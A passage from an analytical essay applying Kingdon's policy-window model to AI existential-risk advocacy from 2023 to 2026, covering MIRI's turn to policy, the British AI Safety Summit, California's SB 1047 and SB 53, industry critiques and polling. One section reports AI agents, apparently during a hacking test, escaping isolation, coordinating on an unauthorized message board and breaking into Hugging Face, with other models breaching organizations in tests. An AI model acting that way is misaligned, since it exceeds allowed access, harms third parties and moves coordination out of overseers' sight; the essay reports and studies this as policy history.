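| Kingdon's model | Policy entrepreneurs | Officials and people close to them | A subject gets onto the governmental agenda, with a proposal ready | Yudkowsky's solution came before his final problem; bursts of attention passed without result | New institutions, recruiting, the lack of a central decision |
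| Scientific/intellectual movements | Organized dissenters | Members of a research field | Followers, prestige and stable institutions | Slow early growth, where recruits came from, the value of new framing | Timing; a start among people of low status |
| Epistemic communities | Recognized experts with shared beliefs | Policymakers | Policy follows the experts' account of the problem | The founders' lack of authority | How an unrecognized group gets a hearing |
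| Institutional entrepreneurs | Founders with resources | Habits and rules that a field takes for granted | A new practice becomes ordinary | The creation of institutes outside computer science | Why those institutes had so little effect on AI research at first |
| Strategic action fields | Challengers | Incumbents and the rules that favour them | A new settlement | The change of mood after neural networks succeeded | Why some of the new incumbents supported the outsiders' concern |

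## The same movement with governments as its target, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a year the British prime minister and the president of the European Commission had spoken publicly about AI and human extinction. Advocates who had spent two decades trying to persuade researchers and donors could now approach officials who wanted advice on AI and had the authority to act on it. They could support bills, help design agencies and prepare for set dates.

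If Kingdon's model fits these years better than it fits 2000, several changes could explain it. The advocates had turned to governments, but AI had also become far more capable, the advocates had much more money, and famous scientists now agreed with them. Even if the advocates had lobbied Congress in 2000, they would probably have failed. There is also little research to compare with. *Looking through a policy window*, a study of how AI got onto the US policy agenda, notes that scholars have rarely applied the multiple streams framework to technology.

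### MIRI changes its mind about governments

In January 2024 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that MIRI had changed its strategy in 2023. It now wanted major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understood such systems far better. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called public communication and policy change its "new top priority", ahead of research.

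Bourgon explained that MIRI had largely lost hope of a technical solution arriving in time. Its director, Nate Soares, had already written in December 2020 that the research push it began in 2017 had mostly failed, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were then more impressive than some of its staff had expected. Politicians and the public were also more receptive than MIRI had expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, the computations that produce advanced AI models. The article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. When Bourgon attended a US Senate forum on AI later that year, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened it by asking those present how likely they thought doomsday was.

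In 2001 Yudkowsky rejected both regulation and a worldwide halt, partly because he thought a single programmer might eventually build a superhuman AI despite any ban. By 2023 the most advanced systems needed thousands of specialized chips in large data centres, which inspectors could find much more easily than a lone programmer. One capable country could still ruin a halt by refusing to take part, a weakness he described in his chapter for Bostrom and Ćirković's book. Bourgon admitted that policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but he thought the other plans he knew of were even less likely to.

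MIRI also had a more modest proposal for governments that would not agree to a halt. They could build an "off switch", the legal powers and technical means to stop a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided to. Bourgon thought this groundwork might become useful if a major AI disaster, short of extinction, alarmed policymakers. Kingdon's entrepreneurs do something very similar while they wait for a window. Yudkowsky had expected public alarm to produce bad laws, and MIRI now wanted to have a better law ready.

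But MIRI did not intend to bargain. In its communications strategy of May 2024, MIRI named policymakers and their staff as its main audience and said that ordinary politics would probably reduce any serious law to an ineffective compromise. It would therefore state its full view bluntly, even if some people stopped inviting it to meetings. Kingdon counted negotiating skill among the advantages of successful entrepreneurs, so MIRI was deliberately giving up one of those advantages. One person at MIRI disagreed with the new priorities and argued that MIRI could contribute more through technical research aimed at governments' scientific advisers and the AI companies than through philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

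As a charity, MIRI could do only limited lobbying, and other organizations did most of the work on actual bills and agencies.

### Britain in 2023

British ministers said in the *National AI Strategy* of September 2021, before ChatGPT existed, that they took seriously the long-term risk from a general AI whose goals did not match people's. But the government's white paper on AI regulation of 29 March 2023 said very little about existential risk and treated it as improbable. ChatGPT had been available for four months by then, so its release had not been enough to change British policy.

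A week before the white paper, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In May, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. On 30 May, the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Bostrom had made the same comparison in 2002, when few politicians would have known who he was.

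AI had caused no disaster in Britain that spring, but Sarah Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, found that Britain changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis, in which people framed AI as a threat to humanity. Her finding agrees with Kingdon's point that a condition becomes a problem only when people interpret it as one, although she focuses more on ideas than on streams and windows.

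The policy stream already contained proposals. In 2021 Jess Whittlestone, then a Cambridge researcher, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that governments should learn to measure and monitor AI systems themselves. Whittlestone later moved to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank on extreme risks. In August 2023 she contributed to a briefing paper in which Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) told the government that Britain was not resilient enough to AI risks and that it was time to act "decisively".

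In the politics stream, Rishi Sunak wanted Britain to be a leader in technology. Hosting a summit suited this ambition and didn't require a vote in Parliament. Sunak also had access to people in the industry. The New Statesman (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind briefed him in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat.

Sunak opened the policy window himself when he announced in June that Britain would hold an AI Safety Summit that autumn. Setting the dates, 1 and 2 November, gave his officials a deadline for finding something to announce. A week before the summit he promised a national AI Safety Institute to test new models, and the Institute for Government, a London think tank, notes that he also proposed an international panel of experts modelled on the one for climate change. At the summit, according to the Institute for Government, participants agreed that developers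 would submit models for governments to test. Sunak could do all this without being especially frightened of AI. *Update on the UK AI Summit and the UK's Plans* quotes him as saying that loss of control over AI was not something people needed "to be losing sleep over right now".

Several people shared the work that Kingdon calls coupling. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, warned in the *Financial Times* in April 2023 about a race to build "God-like AI", and in June the government made him chair of the taskforce that became the institute. Paul Christiano, who had attended MIRI's first research workshop in 2012, joined the taskforce. Byline Times (2023) criticized Christiano's appointment because of his ties to effective altruism, and noted that the government was also working with his research organization, which Holden Karnofsky advised.

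All the parts of Kingdon's model fit here without much stretching, including a window that closed. Whittlestone recalls in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* that by early 2025 the same series of summits had become the AI Action Summit in Paris, where the US vice president, JD Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Britain kept its institute but renamed it the AI Security Institute that February. The UK summit had produced an agency and some promises, but no law. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) had predicted that it would not create a new international regulatory framework.

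### A California law in two attempts

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, published an outline of an AI safety bill in September 2023 and introduced the full version, SB 1047, in February 2024. In California, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that help draft and promote it. The sponsors of SB 1047 included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the organization behind the one-sentence statement on extinction. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes the bill as aimed largely at hypothetical existential risks, and argues that the case for those risks ought to be stronger, given how much political interest there now is.

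California's SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations in training. Hibbard had also suggested a threshold in 2003, but for a machine's speed (10¹⁵ operations per second) rather than the total operations used in training. The bill required developers to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down completely, and it let the state sue them if their models caused catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Hinton and Stuart Russell supported it. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

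Newsom also asked a group of experts, led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, to advise him on what to do instead. Li had been a prominent opponent of the bill. In June 2025 the group recommended that companies disclose more about safety and report dangerous incidents, and that the law protect employees who raise concerns. Wiener already had a narrower bill before the legislature, SB 53, and in July he expanded it to include much of this advice. A proposed federal ban on state AI laws would have made the effort largely pointless, but the US Senate voted 99 to 1 that month to remove it from a budget bill. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

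The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It omits SB 1047's shutdown requirement, the part of that bill most like MIRI's off switch, and doesn't let the state sue over catastrophic harm on the terms SB 1047 proposed. MIRI had warned of this kind of compromise. Someone who wanted a worldwide halt could reasonably call the result a failure. Under Kingdon's model, though, Wiener is a clear success, because he kept promoting an idea after losing, changed it to suit the people whose agreement he needed, and had it ready when the governor's experts reported.

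The June 2025 report opened the clearest policy window, because Newsom had commissioned it and could hardly reject a bill that followed it closely. An observer could have identified this window in advance, unlike most events that people later call windows. The founders of 2000 influenced the law mainly through organizations that younger people had set up, often with money from Open Philanthropy.

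### The Hugging Face incident

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, and had attacked during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

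The incident meets most of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was sudden and unusual, it harmed a particular company, and it was easy to see as a sign of greater harm to come. But officials and the public did not learn everything at once. The most alarming details came out six weeks after the first announcement.

People who expected such an event had been preparing for it. Chatham House (2026) had proposed in March that governments give their AI safety institutes formal crisis-response powers, decide in advance what would trigger those powers, and develop ways to shut models down. It warned that how an incident was framed would determine whether people saw it as an isolated failure or a wider threat. Whittlestone had also advised advocates to prepare "blueprints for regulation" that was not yet politically possible.

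Some of them were using Kingdon's model as a guide. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a Substack essay by gabsherm, cites it in arguing that advocates need proposals and contacts ready before a crisis. One of its examples is the US law on reporting cyberattacks, which passed in 2022 after the SolarWinds hack of 2020. The law drew heavily on recommendations that a federal commission had published nine months before the hack became public. In all three of the essay's examples, however, the proposals came from inside government, so the examples are weaker evidence for what an outside group can achieve.

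AI drew a lot of official attention in the weeks after the Hugging Face incident. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI, and Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) that the company itself was asking for binding regulation. On 25 September the United States announced an agreement with China to set up a channel for AI incidents. Four days later Donald Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, which the Associated Press described in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

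Congress had passed no binding law by early October. In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September for a comprehensive AI bill, but the government's update on AI that month listed no bill on the most advanced systems. The voluntary accord gave no safety institute the crisis powers Chatham House had proposed.

It is hard to say how much of the official activity was due to the incident. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organizations during tests. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and later that month OpenAI paused work on its most capable models after further trouble with its agents. The dates rule out some apparent effects. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into AI companies became public in September, but Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI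 safety* (2026) that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Fortune (2026) reported on 30 July that London politicians had formally recognized AI as a national and global security threat, but two weeks is a short time to organize that from nothing.

The incident therefore looks like a real focusing event that had not yet produced a law. The problem was visible and proposals were available, but the US president opposed binding rules. Clinton's 1993 health care initiative was nearly the reverse, with a willing president but no proposal that the specialists agreed on. Twelve weeks is also too short to judge the outcome, since the cyberattack law took more than a year after SolarWinds.

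### Whether the warning suited the companies

In April 2026 AlgorithmWatch, a German organization that studies automated decision-making, published a rival explanation that gives the advocates much less credit. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with cigarette makers, who fought regulation by insisting that the evidence of harm was too weak. He argues that AI companies instead draw attention to enormous future dangers so that present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small, and can then present themselves as the only people able to control the technology.

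He points out that executives including Elon Musk called for a moratorium in March 2023 but did not observe it. In September 2023, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the statement on extinction and, moments later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. *After the Summit* (2023), a response to the British meeting, also calls it reasonable to suspect that large technology companies influenced the meeting's focus on long-term risks, but allows that shared knowledge of those risks might be valuable in itself.

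Kayser-Bril offers no document showing that the companies planned this, and he thinks it more likely that they noticed how well the story worked. His history is also too simple. A White House report from October 2016 mentioned that superintelligent machines could leave humans extinct, although he says that US government documents from that year did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. The report concluded that the worry should have little effect on current policy. The British strategy of 2021 also mentioned long-term risk. The call for a moratorium came from the Future of Life Institute, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it.

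Advocates have replied to the charge of distraction. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) cites one reply, whose title states that attention to existential risk "Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI". The US government's October 2023 executive order on AI gives this some support, because it covered discrimination, privacy and workers' rights as well as dangerous models. The advocates also had the idea of existential risk from AI long before there was an AI industry for it to serve. And in California, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill most focused on catastrophic risk.

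A company may welcome talk about extinction and still oppose a law that could cost it money, so that last fact is weaker evidence against Kayser-Bril than it seems. His account explains poorly where the concern came from, but it is more convincing about which remedies governments chose. The British summit relied on companies' cooperation, and the American accord of 2026 was voluntary. Kingdon would expect something similar, because a proposal survives more easily when powerful interests can tolerate it.

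David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, made nearly the opposite accusation, that wealthy donors had paid for a campaign of doom. Open Philanthropy, the largest of those donors, told Fortune (2025) that AI had enormous potential but also posed unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view. The donors had paid for access. By the autumn of 2023 Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. But the funding doesn't show whether the fellows' arguments were wrong, or whether members of Congress would have ignored AI without them.

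### A weak theme with voters

Advocates who wanted public pressure on politicians faced a different difficulty. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which warnings about AI would make Americans most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 people, using 18 messages on six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages.

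Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, and it ranked only fourth even among people aged 18 to 24.

Every respondent saw 15 × 4 = 60 messages, so each of the 18 appeared about 3,500 times in the survey, which is plenty. The greater weakness is that each theme had only three messages, so a badly written one can drag down the average, as happened with mental health. The test also forced people to choose between warnings, so it can show that a message about jobs is more compelling than one about extinction, but not that the message about extinction has no effect. It did not record whether anyone signed a petition. Trippenbach and his colleagues work for organizations that want the public to demand AI regulation, so they had a practical reason to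 find a message that works, though no obvious reason to prefer this result.

The same group's earlier survey of about 10,000 people in five countries helps explain the result. In various polls, around 60 percent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, but respondents to this survey ranked AI as a problem well below war, climate change and unemployment. A politician can see that most voters agree with the advocates but that few of them will base their vote on the issue.

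In Kingdon's terms, the politics stream contained little public mood that advocates of action on extinction could use. The British institute and the California law needed little of it, because a prime minister and a governor had their own reasons to act. When a leader is unsympathetic, as Trump was in 2026, the advocates have few voters to threaten him with. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning on jobs and children to create demand for regulation in general. This might work, but a law to protect children from chatbots would not necessarily address superhuman AI, so the advocates would depend on spillover from one subject to the other.

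MIRI was doing almost the reverse by insisting on the full message for everyone. The survey is only partial evidence against this approach, because MIRI's main audience was policymakers and their advisers, and no respondent was answering in either role. *Is technology governance changing*, a study of how the US AI policy agenda developed, found that the public does matter to that agenda, though perhaps not in the way one would expect.

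### Whether the early years prepared officials

Softening up, in Kingdon's model, requires an audience that will later take part in the decision. The advocates rarely spoke to officials from 2000 to 2015, so they could have prepared governments only indirectly, by persuading people officials would later consult.

There is some evidence that the early advocates contributed to the later policy work. Hassabis, who briefed Sunak, had met one of DeepMind's first investors through the Singularity Summit. Christiano, who joined the British taskforce, had begun his career at MIRI's workshop. Karnofsky, once a critic of the Singularity Institute, helped run the organization that paid for much of the later policy work. By 2023 a government that wanted advice on dangerous AI could hire people who had focused on it for ten years, which would have been impossible in 2000.

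But these advisers needed an audience, and improvements in AI did much to create one. Hinton said in 2023 that recent progress had changed his mind about how soon machines might surpass people. He had signed the open letter of 2015, so he already knew the earlier arguments, but he had not left Google over them. MIRI was surprised by how well politicians responded, which it presumably would have expected if it had knowingly been preparing them.

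Records and interviews showing when officials first heard of the idea, and from whom, would be better evidence. If many of the people who designed the British institute had read Bostrom or attended a conference on existential risk before November 2022, the case that softening up occurred would be much stronger. Researchers could also compare the wording of the institute's plans, or of SB 1047, with that of proposals from before ChatGPT.

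Comparing countries would also help, because ChatGPT reached most governments at about the same time, while some countries had many more advocates than others. Britain, which had institutes on existential risk at Oxford and Cambridge, held an AI Safety Summit, while France, which had a smaller community working on such risks, called its meeting the AI Action Summit. The advocates may explain the difference, but the French government also wanted to protect Mistral, a promising AI company, and its summit took place about fifteen months after Britain's.

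The British strategy of 2021 is probably the best evidence so far, since it shows that the concern had reached an official document more than a year before ChatGPT. Ministers had said they took the risk seriously but did very little about it until 2023, which shows that familiarity with the concern had little effect without a policy window.
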